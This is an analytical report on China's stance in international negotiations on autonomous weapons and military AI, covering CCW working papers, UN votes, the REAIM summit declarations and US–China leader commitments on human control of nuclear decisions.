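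The next paper, in 2021, was about military AI in general. Li Song, then China's arms control ambassador, presented it at the Sixth Review Conference. According to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*, he said that countries, "especially great powers", should exercise restraint in developing AI weapons, and that China opposed using AI to seek absolute military superiority. He also wanted more oversight to reduce the risk of proliferation. Unlike the 2018 proposal, this appeal covered development, but it was for restraint rather than a ban and did not specify which weapons a country should give up.

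In 2022 China gave the expert group a working paper that divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable systems, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. An acceptable system could be highly autonomous as long as people kept it under control and could suspend it at any time. It would also have to comply with international humanitarian law, which requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take precautions.

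China's support for a treaty has since come with a condition. In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs told the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that it supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". The researcher Gerald Mako quotes a similar Chinese statement from 2024 in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a Lieber Institute article on an American military academy's website. He explains that China first wants consensus on what the weapons are and how far regulation should go. The condition is reasonable in itself, since states can hardly ban a weapon they have not described, but under the consensus rule a single government can keep it from ever being met.

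### The five features of an unacceptable weapon

China's definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon has five parts. China first listed them in 2018 to describe all autonomous weapons, and in 2022 it used them to describe only those it would ban. Mako reads the definition as requiring a weapon to meet all five parts before the ban would apply.

A loitering munition shows how much depends on this. It is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives at it and explodes. Suppose an army sends one to look for air-defence radars. The drone's software chooses which radar to attack without a person's approval, but an operator can call it back until the last few seconds. Suppose also that its sensors reliably recognise radars and that its software does not change in flight. The last column of the table shows the same drone after the enemy has jammed its radio link.

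| Feature | Meaning | Drone with a working recall | Drone with its link jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It can kill | Yes | Yes |
| Full autonomy | Nobody can intervene during the mission | No | Yes |
| Impossible to terminate | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate effects | It attacks regardless of target and circumstances | No | No |
| Uncontrolled evolution | It learns and expands its abilities beyond what people expect | No | No |
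| **Result if all five are required** | | **Not banned** | **Not banned** |
| **Result if any one is enough** | | **Banned** | **Banned** |

While its recall works, the drone has only one of the five features, far below the ban's threshold. After jamming, it chooses its own target and nobody can stop it, but the ban would still not cover it because it has only three of the features.

If any one of the five features were enough to make a weapon illegal, both versions of the drone would be illegal only because they can kill. The same test would ban rifles, so no government would accept it. A more realistic test would cover lethal weapons that have at least one of the other four features. It would allow the drone that an operator can recall and ban the one that nobody can reach, but armies would then argue about whether a weapon is illegal from the start if its link to the operator might fail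 in battle.

Other proposals base the ban on a different feature. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, according to the Turkish news site Anews (2026). If the drone targeted soldiers instead of radars, the ICRC's ban would cover it even with a working recall. A rule requiring a person to approve every target would forbid the drone in all these cases.

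China's ban would therefore restrict its armed forces very little. Existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and commanders have their own reasons to avoid a weapon that strikes regardless of target, cannot be stopped and changes in unexpected ways. Mako calls China's position "an undeniably comfortable one with little risk". He adds that China is developing many of the capabilities its definition leaves out, but he does not name particular weapons.

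Besides the ban, China proposes rules for acceptable systems, which would still apply to a drone with a working recall. How much they would restrict it depends on what China means by "appropriate" human involvement, and Mako finds that China's statements leave this open. The rules might allow one supervisor to watch 50 drones and recall any of them, or they might require one person for each attack.

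### How China has voted in New York

Because the General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority, its votes are useful evidence of where governments stand. It has considered autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The First Committee votes on a draft in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes in December. Each set of three figures in the table shows votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

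| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | China's vote in the First Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152 in favour | Abstained |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166 in favour | No roll call found |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Abstained |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | No result found | No roll call found |

The United Nations published the 2023 roll call in *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* and the 2025 one in *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). For 2024, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots gives the committee's total in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), but not each country's vote. Anews reports the 2026 figure, also without a list of votes by country. The Assembly's totals for the first two years come from *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at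 the UNGA*, a forum post, and its 2025 total comes from *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

None of these resolutions banned anything. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the 2024 one set up two days of informal talks in New York. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW's parties to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The call had become firmer by October 2026. The ICRC describes that year's resolution as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument.

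The resolution's wording on future negotiation is the more likely reason for China's abstention in 2025, since China wants agreement on definitions first. China's preference for the CCW does not easily explain the vote, because the resolution supported the CCW's work. Reaching Critical Will records that China explained its vote to the committee, so its own reasons may have been different.

The committee also voted separately on 11 paragraphs of the 2025 draft, and China abstained on every one. The United States voted for seven and against four, then opposed the draft as a whole. Russia voted against five, abstained on six and also opposed the whole draft. In the same session, China supported a broader resolution on AI in the military domain, which Russia and the United States opposed, so its abstentions did not reflect a general reluctance to vote on military AI.

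China abstained on both the 2023 and 2025 texts, while other governments changed their positions. An American delegate told the committee in 2023 that her country supported that year's text, but the United States voted against the 2025 text. India opposed the first and supported the second.

One UN record appears to contradict this. The UN library's entry for resolution 80/57, the final version of the 2025 text, which it catalogues as the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), lists China and Russia among 12 "additional sponsors". The note is almost certainly attached to the wrong resolution:

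- Russia had voted against the same text in committee, and China had abstained.
- Five of the 12, Colombia, Guatemala, Mexico, the Philippines and Venezuela, were already on the list of co-sponsors that Stop Killer Robots published in November, so they could not have joined as additional ones.
- The note cites the record of the Assembly's 51st meeting. The Assembly adopted resolution 80/57 at its 52nd, the meeting at which it dealt with the First Committee's texts, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) confirms.

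The sponsors are probably those of a text from the previous meeting, though the library's entry does not identify that text. Without better evidence, the note should not count as Chinese support for the resolution.

### The experts' report of September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it the following week at a preparatory meeting for the Seventh Review Conference. An automatic transcript of the session appears under the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

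The group had held 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In den Bosch kept a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as delegations commented, and its final version became the core of the report. He listed its main parts:

- a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons;
- confirmation that international humanitarian law applies to them;
- a requirement of human judgement and control to ensure that their use complies with the law;
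- measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The report recommended that the Review Conference endorse these elements and decide, again by consensus, how the group should continue. The report created no legal duty. Austria, which leads the resolutions in New York, said the result was "quite below our expectations", because a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had disappeared. Austria did not name the delegations. Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter for the advocacy group Lex International, blames the United States and Russia in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

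The delegations then disagreed about the next step. Austria wanted the conference to open negotiations on a protocol and warned that another mandate for discussion would solve nothing. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions and thought each state should decide for itself how people control such weapons. The United Kingdom asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support", but did not say it should lead to a treaty.

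In a short statement, China welcomed the report, supported the "continuous development of rules" within the Convention and hoped that the conference would agree on a "mutually acceptable mandate" through consensus-based negotiations. In the transcript, "negotiations" refers to how the parties should agree on the mandate. China neither asked for nor opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Its wording was compatible with Austria's proposal or a much weaker one, provided that everyone accepted it.

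China had wanted consensus on a working characterisation of the weapons, and agreement on the scope of regulation, before treaty negotiations began. The group had now agreed on a characterisation, but the scope was still open because states disagreed about which weapons to prohibit. By September 2026 China's conditions were therefore closer to being met than when its delegates had spoken in New York a year earlier.

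### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiations, and the parties discussed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. In September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, by Stop Killer Robots' count. At the conference, nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and Løvold reports that about a dozen supported a one-year deadline.

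Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and its objections over procedure led to the cancellation of several formal meetings. Løvold's account shows how the proposed mandate became weaker in the last two days:

1. By Thursday evening the main parts of the mandate were in square brackets, which diplomats use for wording that they have not agreed. One suggestion was to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate".
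2. On Friday afternoon delegates saw a proposal for a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law. Few of them seemed to know what that meant.
3. During the night, supporters of a treaty gave up the protocol. They offered an instrument with "binding and non-binding provisions" that the parties would presume to be a protocol, and then dropped the presumption too.
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
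5. By 3.30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

Løvold attributes the last changes to Russia, whose head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. He attributes the earlier weakening to Russia and the United States together. The News International names Israel as a third opponent of binding commitments. Løvold advocates a treaty, and his account of the closed meetings relies partly on what delegates told each other in the corridors. But his account of Russia's role is consistent with Russia's public statements. Russia told the First Committee in 2023 that it opposed any binding instrument on these weapons, and in September 2026 it said its position had not changed.

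Leaving the text's legal form open was a bigger loss than the choice of verb. The General Assembly also decided to "elaborate" a text when it began work on the cybercrime treaty in 2019, on a proposal from Russia, but it specified an international convention. In Geneva the parties agreed only on "an instrument". The experts have two years to develop it and may recommend what legal force it should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The parties would have to accept that recommendation by consensus.

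Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Both descriptions are accurate, because states now have a deadline for producing a text but have not promised that it will bind anyone. On the three scales, the new mandate creates no obligation about weapons, describes the text it calls for very loosely and gives the experts no power to decide.

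### What China said at the conference

There is no known record of what China said at the Seventh Review Conference. Løvold's detailed account does not mention China, and neither does Texas Public Radio's report. The Chinese delegation may still have spoken in a formal session without attracting reporters' attention, or argued for one version or another in the closed meetings.

The final mandate was adopted by consensus, which means China did not block it. This does not show whether China would have accepted "negotiate", whether it supported the seven countries' proposal or whether it was content to let Russia object. China often votes with Russia on disarmament, but on autonomous weapons it has abstained where Russia voted no, so China's position can't be reliably inferred from Russia's. China's understanding with the United States on human involvement, reached that same month, was separate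 from the Geneva talks.

### Deliberate ambiguity, or support that others block?

In 2018 Elsa Kania, an American researcher on the Chinese armed forces, described China's approach as strategic ambiguity, and Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Ingvild Bode have since written about the same ambiguity. In this view, China speaks in favour of a ban to gain credit with the many countries that want one, but words its position so that its own programmes can continue. Mako similarly predicts in the Lieber Institute article that the gap between rhetoric and enforceable rules will persist.

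China's position is only partly ambiguous. The five features are fairly clear, but they describe almost no weapon an army would want. The vague parts are "appropriate" human involvement and "when the conditions are mature". A government that wanted others to know its position could clarify both in a page, for example by saying whether one person may supervise 50 armed drones and which definition would be enough for negotiations to begin. Mako found the features unchanged in China's contributions through 2025, and no new Chinese working paper by early 2026.

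This is good evidence that the vagueness suits China, but weaker evidence that China planned it. Positions that several ministries and an army have to approve are often vague because they can all accept vague wording. China is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons, and it reveals very little about its reviews. This secrecy doesn't settle whether the vagueness was planned because, as Mako notes, other major powers also share little about the autonomous weapons they are building.

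In China's defence, the public record suggests that it is more open to a treaty than Russia or the United States. It has supported a binding instrument in principle for ten years, while Russia rejects one and the United States has helped to weaken the mandate. China's abstentions did not stop any resolution, it joined the consensus on the experts' report, and it is not blamed for the result of the November conference in any of the accounts.

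But as long as Russia objects, China can call for a treaty without having to accept a text that restricts its drones. It has also held back when it was free to do more. It abstained on the 2025 resolution, which asked only that states complete the elements with future negotiation in view. In September 2026, after the experts had agreed on the characterisation China wanted, it asked for a "mutually acceptable" negotiating mandate instead of joining Austria's call for one.

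The critics are therefore probably right that China's position leaves its armed forces almost entirely free, but their claim about China's intention is less certain. A Chinese statement from the November conference could change this assessment. If China supported the word "negotiate" in the closed meetings, the defence of its position would be much stronger, because it would have been willing to start negotiating before every condition was met.

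The next two years will provide other evidence, because when the expert group resumes, China will have to say whether the new instrument should be binding and whether its ban should cover only weapons with all five features. If China proposed dropping even the last two requirements, indiscriminate effects and uncontrolled evolution, its proposed ban would cover the jammed drone. This would be the first real restriction China had offered on a weapon that armies might want. Løvold expects states that are serious about a treaty to look for one outside the CCW. Some of them already discuss military AI at the REAIM summits, where no single country can block a declaration the others want to sign.

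## The summits on responsible military AI

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover every military use of AI, from logistics to software that recommends targets. The Netherlands and South Korea started them, and companies and academics attend alongside governments. Each summit has produced a legally non-binding text that governments may endorse. China took part in all three summits but endorsed only the first text, the 2023 Call to Action. The United States endorsed the first two texts but declined to endorse the third.

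### From a general appeal to a working list

| | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 |
| Role of people | Responsible and accountable for decisions | Appropriate involvement, including control over the use of force | AI should support human judgement, not replace it |
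| Nuclear weapons | No clause | Human control over actions critical to their use | No clause |
| Testing and records | Warning against adopting AI without enough testing | Further talks on testing and oversight | Testing, risk assessments, audit trails, incident reports |
| Outside inspection | None | None | None; voluntary exchanges and visits |
| China | Endorsed | Declined | Declined |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Declined |

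The texts became more specific over time. The Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) is addressed to both governments and companies. In ten of its 25 points, the endorsers "recognise", "stress" or "see a need" for something, and in several others they "invite" or "encourage" others to act. Its clearest request to states is to develop national frameworks and principles for military AI. The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) adds subjects such as weapons of mass destruction and legal reviews, but its commitments are mostly to further discussion. Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026) lists steps that a defence ministry could take.

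The three documents differ in how they would apply to software that recommends targets to a commander. Under the Call to Action, a government would "work to ensure" that a person remains responsible for the decision to attack. The Blueprint adds that the staff who use the software should be able to understand, explain and trace its output. Under Pathways, the government would also consider assessing the risks before deployment, test the software for a defined use, train operators before they rely on it, and keep an audit trail that includes incidents. It might also appoint a Chief Responsible AI Officer.

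An inspector with access to the army's files could check most of those steps, but Pathways gives nobody that access. States share information on oversight only "where consistent with national security", and confidence-building is voluntary. Pathways does warn that artificial general intelligence or superintelligence might develop faster than methods for checking it. The New Delhi Declaration of the same month contains no warning as direct.

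### Who endorsed, and when

More than 60 countries had endorsed the Call to Action when the first summit closed on 16 February 2023, according to the Dutch foreign minister in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* (2023). Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* names China among them. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, gives a lower figure of more than 50.

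About 60 of the nearly 100 countries at the Seoul summit adopted the Blueprint in September 2024, and RSIS (2025) counted more than 60 the following January. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* reports that the hosts had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

Pathways began with much less support. Only 35 of the 85 countries present had endorsed it when the summit closed on 5 February 2026, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). (The report also says that China stayed out of the declarations at both earlier summits, but China did endorse the one at The Hague.) RSIS counted 40 endorsements by 26 February, and the host government's list, the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), had 45 by 5 July.

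In July, China and the United States were still not among the governments endorsing Pathways. Four endorsers, Georgia, Kenya, Pakistan and Senegal, signed China's WAICO agreement that month, so endorsing Pathways was evidently compatible with joining a Chinese-led organisation.

### The sentence on nuclear weapons

The most noticeable addition in Seoul was a sentence stating that people should stay involved in, and in control of, every step "critical to informing and executing" a state's decisions about using nuclear weapons.

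The word "informing" makes this sentence broad. Software that searches radar and satellite data for incoming missiles helps inform a decision to launch, even if only a president can give the order. A rule covering only the order would let that software run unsupervised, while the Blueprint would keep people involved in any analysis critical to the decision. The phrase was also not neutral in origin, because the United States, Britain and France had used almost the same words about their own weapons in a joint paper in 2022.

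GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) interprets China's refusal to back the Blueprint as a refusal to make this nuclear promise. No known statement by a Chinese official confirms that interpretation, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is the whole explanation. About 30 of the governments in Seoul did not back the Blueprint, and most of them have no nuclear weapons, since only nine countries do. Two months later, Xi agreed with Biden that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China also declined to back Pathways, which has no nuclear clause.

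However, Pathways builds on the Blueprint and is meant to put its principles into practice, so a government that objected to the nuclear sentence in 2024 could have worried about accepting it indirectly in 2026. Still, the hosts had removed the explicit wording, and neither China nor the United States signed. An expert commission set up through REAIM had recommended going much further, with a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons. RSIS finds it unsurprising that Pathways omits this recommendation, since nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals.

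The Blueprint contained other new material that could have troubled Beijing. It calls for controls to keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring military AI, without defining the term. China might fear that such language would be used to justify more export restrictions, although its own papers also call for limiting proliferation. The Blueprint also acknowledges by name a US-sponsored declaration on military AI. Either point may have contributed to China's decision, but this too is inference.

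### What Chinese officials said

China's foreign ministry did not explain its decision in 2024. The day after the Seoul summit, a Chinese broadcaster asked the ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, about China's attendance. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), she listed the principles China's delegation had presented: prudence, AI for good, a people-centred approach, agile governance and multilateralism. She said other parties had received them well, but she did not mention the Blueprint.

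State media did not explain China's failure to back the document either. Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) complains that foreign outlets "hyped" the failure but does not deny it.

China declined to sign Pathways at A Coruña but expressed support for cooperation. Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, said that China would strengthen exchanges with all countries, "deepen practical cooperation" and contribute to global governance of military AI. He wanted frameworks based on broad consensus, with the UN playing "its due role". The ministry's account, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, gives no reason for declining Pathways.

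Li also set out what China itself would do, which is not in the Initiative or the Action Plan. China would bring AI into its armed forces according to its security needs, "refrain from engaging in an AI arms race" and keep its policy transparent. This undertaking is hard to test, because Li did not define an arms race and a government can always describe its own programme as a response to another country's.

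The reasons most often given for China's refusal in 2026 come from Jin Liang, a journalist at the Beijing Daily, a newspaper of the city's Communist Party. Jin argued that the idea of "responsible use" was vague, that the declaration could entrench Western dominance, and that China needed room to develop military AI while it was catching up. Geopolitechs reports his article separately from the ministry's account. Jin's points may well resemble official thinking, but two of them are hard to reconcile. If the declaration is too vague to be worth much, as he suggests, it could hardly threaten China's freedom to develop weapons, unless Beijing was worried about what later texts would build on it.

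Chinese officials have been consistent on human control. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a paper for the UN, says that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control". Li repeated this in A Coruña, as did Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, in March 2026, when journalists asked about reports that the US military wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI (Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026)). Jiang's statement matters more than a diplomat's in one respect, because his ministry speaks for the armed forces. But none of these statements specifies which systems are "relevant".

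The 2025 paper also calls for testing according to risk level, risk assessment and training, all of which appear in some form in Pathways. It does not call for audit trails, incident reports or visits to facilities. China wants major powers to give up the pursuit of "absolute military advantage" through AI. None of the REAIM texts requires this, but China still endorsed the Call to Action.

### The American declaration

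At the first REAIM summit, the United States launched its own text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which is also a political commitment. Endorsing states accept that military AI must comply with international law and operate within a responsible human chain of command, and that they should take practical measures such as legal reviews, testing and training. Forty-five countries had joined by November 2023, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, which calls China "notably absent". The State Department's count that month was 47, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*.

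There was little reason to expect China to join the American declaration, which its main military rival had written and promoted, and at the same summit China had recommended working through the UN. Its absence is therefore less informative than its refusal of the Blueprint, which came from a group of hosts that included Kenya and Singapore. However, South Korean officials said the Blueprint covered much of the same ground as the American declaration, according to ThePrint, so China may have seen the Blueprint as a way of spreading the declaration.

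### Votes in the General Assembly

The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored resolutions on military AI in the UN General Assembly in 2024 and 2025. The Assembly adopted a separate resolution in 2025 on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. The votes below are those of the full Assembly, listed as in favour, against and abstaining.

| Resolution | Date | Vote | China | United States | Russia |
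|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79/239, military AI | 24 December 2024 | 159–2–5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 80/58, military AI | 1 December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Yes | No | No |
| 80/23, AI in nuclear command | 1 December 2025 | 118–9–44 | Abstained | No | No |

The first of these, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. It encourages states to assess the implications and share good practice, and asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. China sent its views in April 2025, in the paper described above.

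Comparing this resolution with the Blueprint narrows down what China might have disliked. The resolution's preamble refers to safeguards "that relate to human judgment and control over the use of force", which is almost the Blueprint's own language. China voted for those words three months after declining the Blueprint, so they were probably not the obstacle. The resolution leaves out the Blueprint's sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, its reference to "irresponsible actors" and its mention of the American declaration. But the resolution is also less demanding of states and came from the UN, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

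Resolution 80/58 set up informal talks, which took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first such gathering under UN auspices. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told the meeting that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control "at all times" and called for an inclusive, consensus-based framework (*Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges*, Fudan University, 2026). The talks had no power to negotiate. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, it was required to prepare a factual summary of them for the General Assembly's First Committee.

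The United States voted against even this resolution, though it had supported a similar one a year before. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the US delegation said the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

The nuclear resolution demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations lists nine states that voted against it, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia, but not China. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the text or abstained, so China must have abstained. The American and British votes are at least as awkward as China's abstention, because both governments had endorsed similar wording in Seoul.

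### Why decline a text that binds nobody?

Signing all three texts would have earned China better headlines, so its refusals suggest that it expects an endorsement to have consequences. Other governments could cite Pathways and ask an endorser whether it had set up its audit trails, and negotiators would probably use Pathways as the starting point for the next text. China was not alone in its caution. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the summit process, told Reuters that some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies even in a non-binding document. Yet an endorsement can do little to constrain a government. The United States endorsed the Blueprint in 2024 and still voted against the nuclear resolution 15 months later.

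China's preference for the UN explains part of the pattern. China voted for two General Assembly resolutions from the same sponsors whose summit texts it had declined. But an objection to forums it had not shaped does not explain why it endorsed the Call to Action, or why it abstained on the nuclear resolution, which came from the UN.

A wish for freedom of action fits more of the evidence. China accepted the general text of 2023 and two resolutions that mainly called for discussion, but held back from the more specific texts. Pathways, however, would not stop China from building any weapon. It would mostly put pressure on the armed forces to keep records, describe their oversight to other governments and perhaps receive visitors. For an army as secretive as China's, that may be the larger concession. It is therefore more likely that China wanted to avoid scrutiny than that it wanted to stay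 free to build weapons, though this is still a guess.

The American refusal in 2026 needs a different explanation, because Washington had already accepted legal reviews, testing and training in its own declaration. The practical steps in Pathways were therefore unlikely to be the main problem. At the UN, Washington objected to global governance as such. Delegates in A Coruña also said that tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear accepting them while their adversaries do not. Since neither Beijing nor Washington signed, each could point to the other's absence.

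A UN General Assembly resolution that copied the practical steps in Pathways, such as audit trails and incident reports, would help show why China has acted as it has. A vote in favor would suggest that China objects to the summits, while an abstention would make the content the likelier problem. RSIS found no sign of a host for a fourth summit, and UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, described REAIM as "at an inflection point" while the UN talks grow. The next version of these proposals may therefore come to a vote in New York, where China would have to take a recorded position or stay away.

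## Promises between China and the United States

In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the only specific limit on AI that appears in both governments' accounts of a meeting between their leaders. In 2026 Xi and Donald Trump added a dialogue on AI and a direct line for warning of serious AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but as far as reports show, China has not publicly confirmed this.

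These are all political commitments, and most exist only in readouts, the summaries each government publishes after a meeting. A government does not need the other side's approval for its readout, so a promise that appears in both readouts is much better evidence of an agreement than a promise that appears in only one.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Address AI risks through government talks | Set up a government dialogue on AI |
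| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised concern about misuse of AI, including by China | Objected to American restrictions on AI |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A "protocol" on AI, especially to keep models from non-state groups | Launch a government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue and an incident channel | An AI dialogue and an incident channel |
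| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions (Bessent) | Both countries should keep AI under human control (Xi) |

### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and Xi discussed AI at their summit in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, and agreed only that officials should hold talks on it. The South China Morning Post had reported before the summit that they would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, but neither government announced such a pledge.

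The officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials represented the United States, and a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry and repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing the technology. The two sides announced no agreement or second meeting, and the officials did not meet again before Biden left office.

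### What the leaders affirmed in Lima

Six months after the Geneva talks, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima. The White House said they had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. They also stressed that their countries should weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The official Chinese summary also included the commitment on nuclear weapons, which China had never stated before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

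The sentence is short, and it leaves out most of what a military planner would need to know.

- **Definitions.** The leaders did not specify what counts as human control. It could mean a president who questions several advisers, or one who has two minutes to approve what a screen recommends.
- **Verification.** Neither government may check the other's systems, and neither promised to describe its own.
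- **Early warning.** AI may still judge whether missiles are on their way.
- **Targeting.** AI may still choose the targets and draw up the list of possible responses.

Suppose that satellites detect several bright flashes over the Pacific. One program classifies them as missile launches with 97 per cent confidence, another proposes 20 targets for a nuclear counterattack, and a leader gives the order. The leader has kept the Lima promise because a human made the decision. But if the first program mistook sunlight on clouds for missiles, its error has led the leader to start a nuclear war. The REAIM Blueprint, which China declined to endorse two months before the Lima promise, calls for human control over detection and targeting too.

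Verification would have been very hard to add. Nuclear command software is among the most secret that any state owns, and an inspector who saw a human at a console could not be sure that the human would still be there in a crisis. China and the United States also have no nuclear arms control treaty to build on. They resumed official talks on nuclear arms in November 2023, but China suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

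The promise probably required neither country to change its plans. The United States had already said publicly that a person would always make this decision. China says it would never use nuclear weapons first, which in principle gives its leaders more time to think than leaders who might have to fire before their missiles are destroyed. This could change as China's forces grow. The Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030, Asia Financial reports. It also believes China is building the sensors to launch a counterattack before incoming missiles land. The software that classifies the flashes would then matter much more, and the Lima sentence does not cover it.

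The promise is modest but can still be useful. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, called it an important first step towards dealing with a long-term strategic risk. Other governments can now quote it to Beijing, and a Chinese general who proposed letting a machine make the decision would have to argue against Xi's words. It still ranks low on the three scales because it creates no legal obligation, covers only one decision, though precisely, and delegates no authority.

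### The vote on nuclear command systems

A year after Lima, the UN General Assembly voted on resolution 80/23, a broader version of the same idea, on human control of nuclear command, control and communications systems. These systems carry warnings to leaders and orders to the forces. China abstained, and the United States voted against it.

China's abstention is consistent with what Xi affirmed in Lima, since requiring a human leader to order any use of nuclear weapons doesn't require human oversight of every system that contributes to the decision. But the abstention does suggest that Beijing was unwilling to go beyond that commitment, even in a non-binding resolution.

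The American vote is harder to reconcile with the Lima commitment, although the United States had a new president by then. No other nuclear-armed state backed the resolution either. They may all have objected more to other countries setting conditions on their arsenals than to the resolution's wording. If so, a broader promise on AI and nuclear weapons is more likely to come from talks among the nuclear powers than from the General Assembly.

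### A dialogue with two names

Little further cooperation on AI followed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days after the summit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two presidents had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence" (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). Bessent had already told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol", especially to keep non-state groups from getting the most powerful models, but Guo did not mention such groups.

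Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University expected a broader agenda than in 2024, perhaps including the effect of AI on youth employment. He thought discussing American chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. In Geneva, the Chinese side had raised its complaint about restrictions during the AI talks themselves.

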